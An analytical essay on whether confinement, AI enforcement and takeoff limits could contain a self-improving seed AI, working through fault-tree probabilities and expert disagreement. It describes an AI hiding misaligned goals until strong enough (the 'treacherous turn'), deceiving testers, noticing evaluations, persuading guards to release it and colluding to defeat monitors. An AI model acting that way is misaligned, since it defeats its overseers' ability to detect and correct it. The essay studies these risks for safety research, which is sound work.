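# Containment of seed AI: can confinement and enforcement stop a self-improving AI from taking over?

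## What a seed AI is and what containment is meant to prevent

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence that can start a chain of improvements to its own software or hardware that could end in superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In this process, called recursive self-improvement, each AI builds or becomes a more capable AI, which then does the same. Containment is any measure meant to keep an AI from gaining the power to take over the world. Such measures may restrict the AI's self-improvement, restrict what it can do outside its own computer, or use other AIs to hold it back. Researchers disagree about whether any of these measures could work against an AI far more capable than the people who designed them, and some doubt that such an AI is possible.

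### Good's argument

The worry that machines might take over is nearly as old as the computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). The off switch is perhaps the simplest containment measure anyone has proposed, but Turing does not seem to have trusted it for long. In another text from the same year, included in Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Turing expected the machines to take control at some stage.

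The statistician Irving John Good developed the idea over several papers. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, added that sooner or later there should be only one such machine, an oracle controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

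Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) gives the version of the argument that later writers cite. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

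An article on Gizmodo points out that writers who repeat the argument often omit the condition. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the passage but stops just before it. The omission matters because the condition is strange. People would learn how to control the machine by asking it, which works only if it is already docile. Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, but he did not know whether that value would be positive or negative. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000.

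Chalmers divided the argument into three separate premises, that there will be human-level AI, that it will soon lead to AI more intelligent than any human, and that this AI will soon lead to superintelligence. Each premise holds only in the absence of what Chalmers calls defeaters, which include disasters, a lack of inclination to go on, and active prevention. The argument depends mainly on an assumption of proportionality, that a gain in intelligence brings at least as large a gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is δ times as intelligent as the one before, intelligence grows by a factor of δⁿ after n generations. A hundredfold gain then takes log 100 / log δ generations, or 49 generations if each gain is 10 percent. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, there is no explosion, because intelligence levels off about 21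 percent above where it began.

The argument does not depend on intelligence being a single quantity. Chalmers shows that it also works for programming ability, provided that better programmers build even better ones and that other abilities of interest increase with programming ability.

### From seed AI to catastrophe

Good's argument covers the path to superintelligence but not how superintelligence leads to disaster. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) divides the full path to catastrophe into five steps and uses them to build a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that must combine for the catastrophe to happen. The table pairs each step with the measures that could interrupt it.

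| Step | What happens | Measures against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Humans create a seed AI | Review boards that stop or redirect risky projects |
| 2 | The seed AI begins to improve itself recursively | Takeoff limits |
| 3 | One or more superintelligences result | Takeoff limits that halt the chain partway |
| 4 | A superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage | Confinement, AI enforcement, enhancement of human abilities |
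| 5 | It uses the advantage to cause a global catastrophe | Goal safety, deterrence |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough to achieve complete world domination. Containment succeeds if no AI ever gains a decisive strategic advantage.

Many kinds of system might serve as the seed. A human-level AI would be enough, since humans can already program AIs. Barrett and Baum also list an emulation of a whole human brain, designs based partly on the brain, and an AI that is below human level in most respects but especially good at coding and AI research. The last of these is the least exotic now that AI systems do part of the research at the companies that build them.

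The rise from seed AI to superintelligence is called the takeoff. A hard takeoff happens too fast for anyone to intervene, while a soft takeoff is slow enough that people can. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) gives three ways a sudden jump might happen. A conceptual breakthrough might let AIs run on far less hardware, so that existing computers could suddenly run many more of them. AIs might use fast hardware to develop faster hardware. Or an AI might cross a threshold of intelligence beyond which it can rewrite its own software faster and faster.

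Chalmers repeats a simple calculation from earlier writers about the hardware route. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are AIs running on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three. However many doublings follow, the total time never exceeds four years. Physical limits would end the process before speeds became infinite, though perhaps only at a level far above the human one.

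According to work that Barrett and Baum cite, a takeoff is more likely to be soft if someone builds the seed AI early, because the hardware and programming tools available then would slow it down. An early start therefore helps containment but leaves less time to design safe goals.

Barrett and Baum make the moral assumption, without endorsing it, that humanity's loss of control over its own future is not in itself a catastrophe. They therefore treat gaining the advantage and misusing it as separate steps. Someone who thinks the loss of control is already a catastrophe would merge the two, and would consider even a superintelligence with good goals and unlimited power a failure.

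### The kinds of containment, and what is not containment

Takeoff limits restrict an AI's ability to improve itself recursively. They can keep a seed AI from starting to improve itself, or stop its successors before they reach superintelligence.

Confinement consists of restrictions that designers build into an AI's hardware or software to limit its effect on the rest of the world. Examples include a metal box that blocks radio signals and code that keeps an AI from moving physical objects. Barrett and Baum add that a confinement measure must itself leave the rest of the world roughly unchanged, apart from effects such as someone having to buy the box. They also note that confinement does not necessarily make anyone safer. Some researchers argue that an AI connected to the world could, in some circumstances, be safer than one confined by isolation.

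In AI enforcement, one or more AIs (the enforcers) prevent other AIs (the rivals) from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. An enforcer has to be able and motivated to act. If the first AI to pull ahead is likely to stay ahead, its designers have to make it an enforcer from the start.

Besides takeoff limits, confinement and AI enforcement, Barrett and Baum also count measures by the rest of society as containment. They mention enhancing human abilities, for instance with brain-computer interfaces, so that people could keep up with a soft takeoff. A government shutting down a dangerous project would also fit their definition.

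Containment differs from both goal safety and deterrence. Goal safety means giving an AI goals that would not lead it to cause a catastrophe even if it had the power to. Deterrence leaves an AI with the power and the harmful goal, but persuades it that acting on the goal is not in its own interest. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to play good chess, and which would hoard the world's resources to play better. Goal safety would replace that goal with one that leaves room for people. Deterrence would threaten the AI with something that would harm its chess more than hoarding would improve it. Containment would leave the goal unchanged and keep the resources out of reach. Deterrence looks like the weakest of the three once the AI is dominant, and Bostrom argues that nobody could deter an AI that held a decisive strategic advantage.

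### Three borderline cases

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Barrett and Baum use it as an example of confinement. Sotala and Yampolskiy class it among AIs that are safe because of their internal design, and Chalmers also treats it as an internal matter, an AI that lacks goals of its own. Both classifications can be right, depending on why the AI does nothing else. If its designers have given it a text channel and blocked every other action, the restriction is confinement, and its strength doesn't depend on the AI's goals. If nothing blocks the AI and it simply has no aim beyond answering, safety does depend on its goals. A real oracle might well combine the two, and anyone deciding how far to trust it would have to test them separately.

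Keeping an AI off any network seems to be the simplest form of confinement, and it may also limit takeoff if the AI would need outside computers to grow. The usual proposal, as Bloom and Multicore describe it in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, still lets a human talk with the AI, and even showing people text from the AI carries some risk. Chalmers argues that some such channel is unavoidable, since an AI that affects no one is useless and merely observing it lets information out. Confinement therefore has to allow the AI some effect on the world, but too little to yield a decisive strategic advantage. If the AI persuades someone to let it out, the confinement has failed.

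Using one AI to stop another is enforcement, even when the enforcer is a modest program that reads the other's output and blocks some of it. If the developer installs that program inside the same system, it also counts as confinement. A powerful enforcer is a harder case, because it may gain a decisive strategic advantage by suppressing every rival, leaving the enforcer itself uncontained. Enforcement also assumes that the AIs stay separate. Good expected that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would make contact, perhaps by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into one. He welcomed this as a possible route to world government, but it would defeat any plan that relied on one machine to restrain the other.

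### Why contain an AI that is supposed to have safe goals

The main reason to contain an AI is that its designers cannot be sure of its goals. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the view that every moral theory so far would have bad consequences if a superintelligence followed it to the letter. For example, a machine told to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible might alter their brains so that they preferred whatever was easiest to supply. A seed AI's good goals might also be lost as it improves itself or creates successors. Chalmers imagines a crisis in which an AI must create a powerful successor immediately to save the world and has no time to get the successor's values right.

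Containment is a second defence against such mistakes. In Barrett and Baum's account, a catastrophe requires both that an AI has a decisive strategic advantage and that it acts unsafely, so either good containment or good goals would be enough to prevent it. Containment is harder than this suggests, because an AI with safe goals has little reason to break out, so containment is really tested only when the goals have gone wrong.

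Containment also gives designers time. Even those who believe they have built a benign AI will want to check before they give it free access to the world, and Chalmers proposes that they do so while the AI lives in a simulated world. He calls a simulation from which nothing leaks an unattainable ideal, because a superintelligence that wanted to leave almost certainly would. Containment is more likely to work for the early AIs in the chain. Chalmers also describes a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which designers give each generation a strong aversion to creating the next, study it, and only then decide whether to proceed. This serves the same purpose as a takeoff limit, but it relies on the AI's goals, so it fails if the designers have got the aversion wrong.

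Similarly, Sotala and Yampolskiy place confinement among the promising approaches for the medium term, and for the long term they look to AIs that learn human values or have human-like designs. However, Chalmers concedes that companies and states in a race have reason to skip any constraint that slows them down.

### If there is no takeoff

The discussion so far assumes that a takeoff can happen. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) argue that nobody has good grounds to believe it will. They hold that belief in something momentous and unseen requires either a sound argument or direct observation. They find neither here, and conclude that believers are fideists, people who believe without evidence or against it. Their main observation, that a sharp toddler far surpassed any machine at natural language, is now outdated because of language models. The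 lack of proof is still a good objection to anyone who is certain of a takeoff, but planning for containment doesn't require certainty. Barrett and Baum, who cite the Bringsjords' doubt, reply that even a small chance deserves serious attention when the stakes are this high.

Other critics, such as Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), argue that AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible. According to the University at Buffalo's announcement, *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*, they reason that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that no mathematical model of such a system can run on a computer. Rapaport replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they show only that it is impossible in practice with present mathematical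 techniques, and that an imperfect model may be good enough. This objection seems right, since an AI need not copy a brain to match what a brain can do.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) challenges a narrower target, arguing that the assumption that intelligence would grow so fast is scientifically implausible and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has defended it successfully. This is the more serious challenge because the explosion depends heavily on the rate of return. In the earlier example, steady gains produced a hundredfold rise, while halving gains produced a rise of a fifth. Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but answers that a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still produce some of the effects of an explosion.

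If the sceptics are right, takeoff limits would have no purpose, but confinement and enforcement would keep much of theirs. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how humans could lose control without an intelligence explosion, by handing over one decision after another to AIs until people can no longer easily replace them. AIs would also be easy to copy, so a design no cleverer than a person could exist in enormous numbers. Barrett and Baum mention the possibility that an AI well below human level in most respects might still surpass people at taking control of other computers and coordinating its own copies. Containing systems like these would be easier than containing a superintelligence, because the people who designed the barriers could still hope to understand the systems they were containing.

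## How containment can fail, as a fault tree with numbers

A fault tree is a diagram that works back from an accident to its causes. The accident, called the top event, is at the top, the events and conditions that would directly cause it are in the layer below, their causes are in the layer below that, and so on. Logic gates connect the layers. An AND gate means that all the lower events must happen for the upper one to happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Engineers who can estimate the probabilities of the lowest events can calculate the probability of the accident. For two independent events with a probability of 0.1 each, an AND gate gives 0.01 and an OR gate gives 0.19.

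Fault trees come from industries such as nuclear power. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, their first large-scale use was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Fault trees suit a reactor because engineers know its parts and most of the ways they can break. Jackson and colleagues think such methods fit AI poorly without a lot of adaptation, because nobody can list in advance all the ways a general-purpose system might fail. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses other methods instead of fault trees, ones that can represent hazards that build up gradually without any single control failing. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), however, argue that risk analysts can adapt fault trees to advanced AI. Barrett and Baum admit that their tree is wrong,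 as all models are, but defend it as a way to find the main uncertainties.

### The six conditions and the branches under containment

Barrett and Baum call their fault tree ASI-PATH, short for Artificial Superintelligence Pathways Model. Its top event is a global catastrophe, which happens only if a superintelligence both has a decisive strategic advantage and acts unsafely. Each of these requires three conditions, so there are six in all:

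1. A takeoff that ends in superintelligence is possible.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

Since all six conditions are necessary, removing any one would prevent the catastrophe. People can influence some conditions much more than others. For instance, nobody can change whether a takeoff is possible, but containment depends largely on what developers build.

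In the fault tree, "containment fails" branches into the failure of takeoff limits and the failure of what Barrett and Baum call superintelligence containment. Superintelligence containment includes confinement and AI enforcement, and is meant to hold an AI that has already become superintelligent.

Takeoff limits fail if the AI achieves either a hard or a soft takeoff, and either kind could come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. These are OR gates, so the limits have to block every route. For example, if designers had a 90 percent chance (an invented figure) of blocking each of three independent routes, there would be a 27 percent chance that at least one stayed open.

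Superintelligence containment fails if the AI escapes or if its developers never contained it. Barrett and Baum suggest that developers might not use containment because they can't build it, expect it to fail, or want their AI to dominate. Even an excellent method of confinement wouldn't help if the developers didn't use it, so Barrett and Baum attach review boards to this part of the tree. The AI could escape through flaws in the barrier, by persuading or tricking the people guarding it, or by affecting the outside world in a way the designers had overlooked.

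Barrett and Baum are inconsistent about how the two main branches join. They write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* if superintelligence containment fails. The next sentence restates this, but says that a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage if a seed AI takes off *and* the resulting superintelligence is not contained. If, for illustration, each branch independently had a 0.5 probability of failure, the overall probability of failure would be 0.75 with an OR gate and 0.25 with an AND gate.

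The "and" reading is right, because containment succeeds as long as no AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. If takeoff limits hold, there is no superintelligence to contain. If they fail but confinement holds, the superintelligence exists but doesn't gain the advantage. Containment therefore fails only when both branches fail. On the "or" reading, it would fail whenever takeoff limits did, even if the resulting superintelligence were perfectly confined.

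Even with the right gate, the tree covers only catastrophes that a superintelligence causes. Takeoff limits could work perfectly and still not stop an AI that gained the advantage by taking over other computers without becoming superintelligent.

### The 2017 estimates

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, assign probabilities to the tree's six conditions. They multiply these to get the probability of catastrophe, because AND gates join the conditions. For convenience, they set three of the probabilities to 1, assuming that a takeoff is possible, that people create a seed AI and that nothing deters the superintelligence. The result then depends on the other three conditions, one about containment and two about goals.

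For these, Baum and colleagues used the views of Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, who disagree about all three. Goertzel is an AI researcher who works on OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. Baum and colleagues themselves chose probabilities that seemed to fit each man's arguments, then weighted each position by how plausible they found it.

| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted probability |
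|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |

The weighted probability for containment is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51, and the other two rows work the same way. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905, or about 0.25. Bostrom's figures alone give 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.51, and Goertzel's give 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1. Weighting the two sets equally gives about 0.26.

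In the second row, Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about how hard it is to give an AI human values. Bostrom thinks a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be much easier to build in. Goertzel agrees that human values are harder to learn than most things, but thinks AIs are getting good at learning complicated things. The third row is about whether an AI would keep its goals. Bostrom argues that it would protect them, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. Goertzel suggests that very intelligent minds might all arrive at similar values, though he concedes those values might permit things people would abhor.

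Bostrom's total is about five times Goertzel's, and containment contributes the least to the gap. Bostrom's figure is 2.25 times Goertzel's in the second row and 1.9 times in the third, but only 1.2 times for containment. Baum and colleagues kept the containment difference small because the two men disagree about only one factor in containment, which is how well people can judge an AI's values and so notice early that they need to contain it. Containment also depends on the speed of the takeoff and the strength of the barriers.

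The authors admit that they had no justification for setting three of the probabilities to 1. They say that 0.25 is probably an overestimate because nobody is certain to create a seed AI, though that reason is somewhat weaker now that AIs do some AI research themselves. They chose the other figures with little effort, and some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. A single very low probability would make the whole product very low. Bostrom and Goertzel could also both be wrong, and allowing for other positions could put the total almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The figures would also differ from one seed AI to another, depending on its design and on how hard people tried to make it safe.

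The weighting also treats the three disputes as unrelated. Someone who thinks either Bostrom or Goertzel is right about all three, with equal probability, should average the two totals, which gives 0.31 instead of 0.26.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) raises a more basic objection to estimates of this kind, that a single probability hides how much the estimator doesn't know. It proposes three numbers that add up to 1, for certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. A probability of 0.25 could stand for 0.25, 0.75 and 0, meaning strong evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely, or for 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, meaning almost no evidence either way. As the 2017 paper describes it, its estimate is much closer to the second case.

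### Would a dangerous AI give itself away?

The difference between 0.6 and 0.5 comes from a dispute about whether an AI with bad goals could hide them. If people discover such goals while the AI is still weak, they can reprogram it, shut it down or contain it.

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which researchers test a seed AI in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. The AI behaves better as it becomes more intelligent, so they let it out. Once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning and starts reshaping the world to suit its own values. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

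Baum and colleagues divide the process into stages. At a low level of intelligence, the AI's values may differ from human ones, but the difference doesn't show because the AI can do only simple tasks. At an intermediate level, it realises that people would change it or shut it down if they knew, and finds that it can pretend to share their values. At a high level, it takes control.

Goertzel doubts that an AI could get through the intermediate stage. People would still be cleverer than the AI and in charge of it, and "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". To deceive them, the AI would have to know what behaviour they object to and how to fake what they want, and it would probably do something objectionable before it had learned both. Baum and colleagues call this the sordid stumble. They point out that the outcome also depends on how hard people look for deception, since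 an AI that lies badly can still succeed if nobody is checking.

But Bostrom's idea covers more than lying to survive. An AI might let people shut it down if it expected them to build a successor with similar goals. It might malfunction in a way that gave the engineers false confidence in their next design. In another of Bostrom's examples, the AI has nothing to hide at first. Its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and it does so by being helpful and earning money until it is clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Testers would have found no problem before that point, because the AI was behaving well. Goertzel's argument doesn't apply to this case, because the AI has no lie to maintain.

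In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to think it especially likely. He suggests experimenting on AIs below human level to find out when they turn against people and whether a good relationship with their creators makes a difference.

In 2017 there was little evidence of this kind, and Baum and colleagues gave the sordid stumble a weight of 0.9. They reasoned that AIs could already recognise faces but were nowhere near able to outwit people with elaborate lies. They also thought an AI would misbehave long before it could deceive anyone, leaving plenty of time to contain it.

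The first of these points no longer holds. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites tentative evidence that AI systems may pretend to share human goals, and Lohn mentions evidence that models kept up deceptive behaviour 85 percent of the time. Experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues also worried about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to notice when it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, good results reveal little about what it will do elsewhere. Current systems are still a long way from the turn that Bostrom describes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at hiding their actions and evading oversight, among other things. Axios adds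 that some agents, AIs that act on their own, have recently behaved maliciously.

Goertzel's "sordid stumble", the expectation that AIs will misbehave before they can deceive people well, has held up better. Researchers have caught AIs deceiving people, roughly as he predicted. But nobody can count the deceptions that went unnoticed, and more capable models may be better at hiding theirs. A weight of 0.9 on the sordid stumble now looks too high, and something closer to 0.5 seems easier to defend.

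Equal weights would raise the probability that containment fails from 0.51 to 0.55, and the probability of catastrophe from 0.25 to 0.27. The effect is small because Baum and colleagues give containment failure probabilities that differ by only 0.1 between the two positions, and that choice now seems more doubtful than their choice of weights. If a developer tests an AI before deciding how tightly to confine it, an AI that fools the testers may face little confinement. If containment failed with a probability of 0.9 (an invented figure) against an AI capable of a treacherous turn, equal weights would give a probability of 0.7 for containment failure and about 0.35 for catastrophe.

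### Failures with a shared cause

Several layers of protection can look extremely safe because multiplying their failure probabilities gives a tiny number. Dung and Mai give the example of ten safeguards that each have a 0.1 probability of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.0000000001. If they are perfectly correlated, so that one fails only when all the others do, the probability is still 0.1, and nine of the safeguards add no protection.

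Real safeguards will usually be somewhere in between. Suppose a developer uses three containment measures: a cap on the AI's computing power, a computer with no network connection, and a second AI that watches the first. All the numbers here are invented. If each measure fails with probability 0.3 and the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.3³ = 0.027.

Now suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the AI is capable enough to defeat all three measures. For each measure's overall failure rate to stay at 0.3, it must fail with a probability of 0.125 in the remaining cases, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. If the measures fail independently in those cases, the probability that all three fail is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 0.20. That is more than seven times the earlier figure, although no single measure has become less reliable. A developer who tested the measures one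 at a time would see no difference between the two situations.

A fourth measure of the same kind would hardly help. If failures were independent, it would lower the probability from 0.027 to about 0.008, but with the shared cause the probability stays at about 0.20. A measure that works equally well however capable the AI is would help more. Even if it failed half the time, it would lower the probability to about 0.10. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that, when setting research priorities, a fairly unreliable technique can be worth more than a reliable one if it doesn't fail in the same conditions as the others.

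Their own analysis concerns alignment techniques, which try to make an AI's goals or behaviour safe, rather than containment. They compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, and find that the techniques that are cheap and fit standard training methods share almost all their weaknesses. They call the analysis exploratory, and it rests more on argument than on experiment. But several of the conditions would also threaten containment. A sudden jump in capability could overwhelm barriers designed for a weaker AI, and AIs that colluded would defeat any plan that relied on one to watch another. The developers can also be a shared cause of failure, because a company that fears losing a race might relax all its safeguards at once.

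In ASI-PATH, the AI's intelligence is a shared cause that affects much of the tree. If takeoff limits fail, confinement has to hold against an AI more intelligent than anyone meant to build. The probability that superintelligence containment fails therefore has to be estimated for the case where takeoff limits have already failed. Estimating the two failures separately and multiplying them would be a mistake. Similarly, the 0.51 for containment has to mean the chance of failure against an AI with unsafe goals, which would try to break out. A single figure also doesn't show that each new generation of AI tests the barriers again.

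Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume independence, and that this is rarely justified. Dependence is hard to model partly because there are so many pairs to consider. Five quantities have ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities have forty-five. The six conditions of ASI-PATH have fifteen, not counting the branches below them. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others, can represent these relations, but standard ones cannot contain loops such as recursive self-improvement.

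### Isolation and the learning of human values

A containment measure can also make a failure elsewhere in the tree more likely. Baum and colleagues discuss this problem for confinement. Taking an AI off the internet and shielding it from radio signals should make containment less likely to fail, but it might make the attempt to give the AI safe goals more likely to fail. AIs learn to recognise faces from large collections of images, often with people correcting them, and they might learn human values in a similar way, from many examples of human decisions and from human trainers. An AI with little access to people might learn those values badly.

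Baum and colleagues give weighted figures of 0.51 for the failure of containment and 0.55 for the failure to make the goals safe, which multiply to 0.28. They don't estimate how much isolation would change either figure, so the changes here are invented. Suppose isolation lowers the 0.51 to 0.31 but raises the 0.55 to 0.90. It would prevent about two fifths of containment failures, but the product would still be 0.28, so the risk of catastrophe would not change. If isolation raised the 0.55 only to 0.70, the product would fall to 0.22 and isolation would be worthwhile.

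Isolation can raise the probability that the AI ends up without safe goals to at most 1. So if isolation brought the probability that containment fails below 0.28, it would reduce the overall risk even if the AI were then certain to end up without safe goals.

This may also help explain why Bostrom favours isolation and Goertzel opposes it. Baum and colleagues assign Bostrom a 0.9 probability that people fail to make the AI's goals safe even without isolation, so on his figure isolation can't make that failure much more likely. On Goertzel's figure of 0.4, isolation could make it up to two and a half times as likely, by cutting off the contact with people from which the AI might otherwise learn human values.

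In the 2015 review, Goertzel quotes Bostrom's proposal for a tightly controlled international project whose scientists might live in physical isolation and communicate with the world through one carefully vetted channel. Baum and colleagues take this as support for strong confinement, though it confines the scientists rather than the AI. It would still leave the AI with few people to learn from. Bostrom also expects trial and error to contribute little to controlling a superintelligence, so he would see less value in the experience that an open project would gather. And if a treacherous turn is likely, wider contact gives a deceptive AI more people to manipulate.

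Goertzel's objection is partly political, since the plan would give a very small group control over a very powerful technology. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) also argue on technical grounds that as little self-improvement as possible should happen in isolation, because an AI that deals with people and other AIs while it modifies itself is presumably less likely to change in an unwanted way. This would work only if the AI had a strong built-in motive to consult others, and they accept that it might slow the AI's progress. An open project would also let many more people look for mistakes, but they concede that malicious groups could copy the code. They don't consider either approach a complete solution.

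Baum and colleagues mention the possible compromise of putting a large collection of human decisions and ethical reflections inside the confinement. Language models have made this more plausible, since they learn a great deal about what people value from recorded text. But an AI can know what people value without caring about it, and one planning a treacherous turn could use that knowledge to pass tests. Goertzel's 2016 paper *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems* proposes that an AI will probably adopt human values genuinely if people teach it through interaction and experience while its intelligence rises towards the human level. If the interaction is what matters, a collection of texts is a poor substitute.

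Developers could also ease the trade-off by isolating the AI more strictly as it becomes more capable. While it is weak, they could let it learn from many people at fairly low risk, because they could still stop it if it misbehaved. But if its values changed during later self-improvement, they would lose the benefit of that early teaching, and by then they would have fewer opportunities to notice the change.

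## Limiting the self-improvement itself

Takeoff limits act earlier than any other form of containment, so they only have to hold back a seed AI or one of its early successors, not a superintelligence. A limit that only slows self-improvement can still help if it turns a hard takeoff into a soft one, because people then have time to study each generation and prepare stronger barriers for the next.

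Self-improvement is hard to limit because it looks a lot like ordinary AI development. A company that uses its current model to help build the next one is already doing part of what a seed AI would do. Any limit has to separate permitted work from prohibited work, and someone has to be able to tell when a developer violates it.

### Three routes to takeoff

Barrett and Baum give each of their three routes to takeoff a hard and a soft version.

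| Route | Hard takeoff | Soft takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| More hardware | The AI quickly spreads across computers that already exist | The AI gains computers gradually |
| Faster hardware | The AI quickly develops faster computers | The AI develops faster computers gradually |
| Better software | The AI quickly develops smarter AI software | The AI develops smarter software gradually |

The hard version of the first route needs a hardware overhang, a large stock of computing power that an AI could suddenly put to better use. Chip makers and governments can influence the size of this stock, and data centre operators can control which programs run on it. Once the computers exist, the only remaining limit is on the AI's access to them, which is a matter of confinement. Barrett and Baum mention that the soft version may be doubtful because an AI able to get more hardware than its designers intended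 could probably get most of the world's hardware at once. That assumes the AI takes the computers without permission. If a company kept buying more for it instead, the company's board or a regulator could stop the purchases.

Self-improvement through faster hardware is probably the easiest kind to police, because someone has to manufacture the chips. Barrett and Baum suggest that people with enhanced abilities might contain a soft takeoff driven by hardware better than one driven by software, since they could control the AI's access to the equipment. Ordinary people who own the factories have the same advantage. Manufacturing time also limits the speed of improvement. In the calculation that Chalmers repeats, each doubling takes less time than the last, but if a factory needs three months to produce each new chip, no doubling can take less than three months, however fast the designers think.

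Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a reduction in the training compute (computing work) needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or data. A developer can make such progress on computers it already owns, without building a factory or buying anything, and outsiders may learn of it only when the company releases a model. Unless someone else has access to the developer's records, only the developer is sure to be able to limit this progress. AI systems are already speeding up this kind of research.

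### When software progress accelerates by itself

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expresses the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

rate of improvement = design effort / resistance to improvement

Bostrom calls the effort that goes into improving an AI "optimisation power" and the resistance to improvement "recalcitrance". Resistance tends to rise as researchers use up the easy ideas. While people do the research, effort rises only as fast as companies can hire. Once AIs do the research, every improvement to them adds to the effort, and progress accelerates if effort rises faster than resistance. Banning the use of AIs as researchers would reduce the effort, and a shortage of computers for experiments would raise the resistance.

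Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, studied in 2025 when this could happen with software alone. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a common way to estimate the parameter that decides the matter:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of inputs to AI research

The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the research input doubles. In the models Davidson describes, once AIs have taken over the research, software progress accelerates by itself if r is above 1 and slows because of diminishing returns if r is below 1.

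A simple version shows why 1 is the dividing line. In this version, the input is all the research done so far, and AIs do the research on a fixed stock of computers. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the previous doubling also doubled the AI labour that the computers can supply, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the last. With r at 1, every doubling takes equally long. With r at 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, and with r at 2, about 0.7 times as long.

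Suppose, as an invented example, that the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The second takes 8.4 months, the third 5.9 and the fourth 4.1. As the doublings continue, the total time approaches 40 months.

Suppose also that a safety team needs six months to review each generation and reviews them in order. It finishes the first review in month 18, before the second generation arrives in month 20. It finishes the second in month 26, just after the third generation appears, and never catches up again. When it finishes the fourth review in month 38, there have been nine doublings, so the newest AI is 32 times as capable as the one the team has just approved.

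If no developer may start on the next generation until the review of the current one is over, the ninth doubling comes in about month 86 instead of month 38, and doublings are always at least six months apart. This compulsory pause limits the takeoff itself, whereas a review that runs alongside development only produces information about AIs that are already out of date. The pause works only if every developer close to the frontier observes it.

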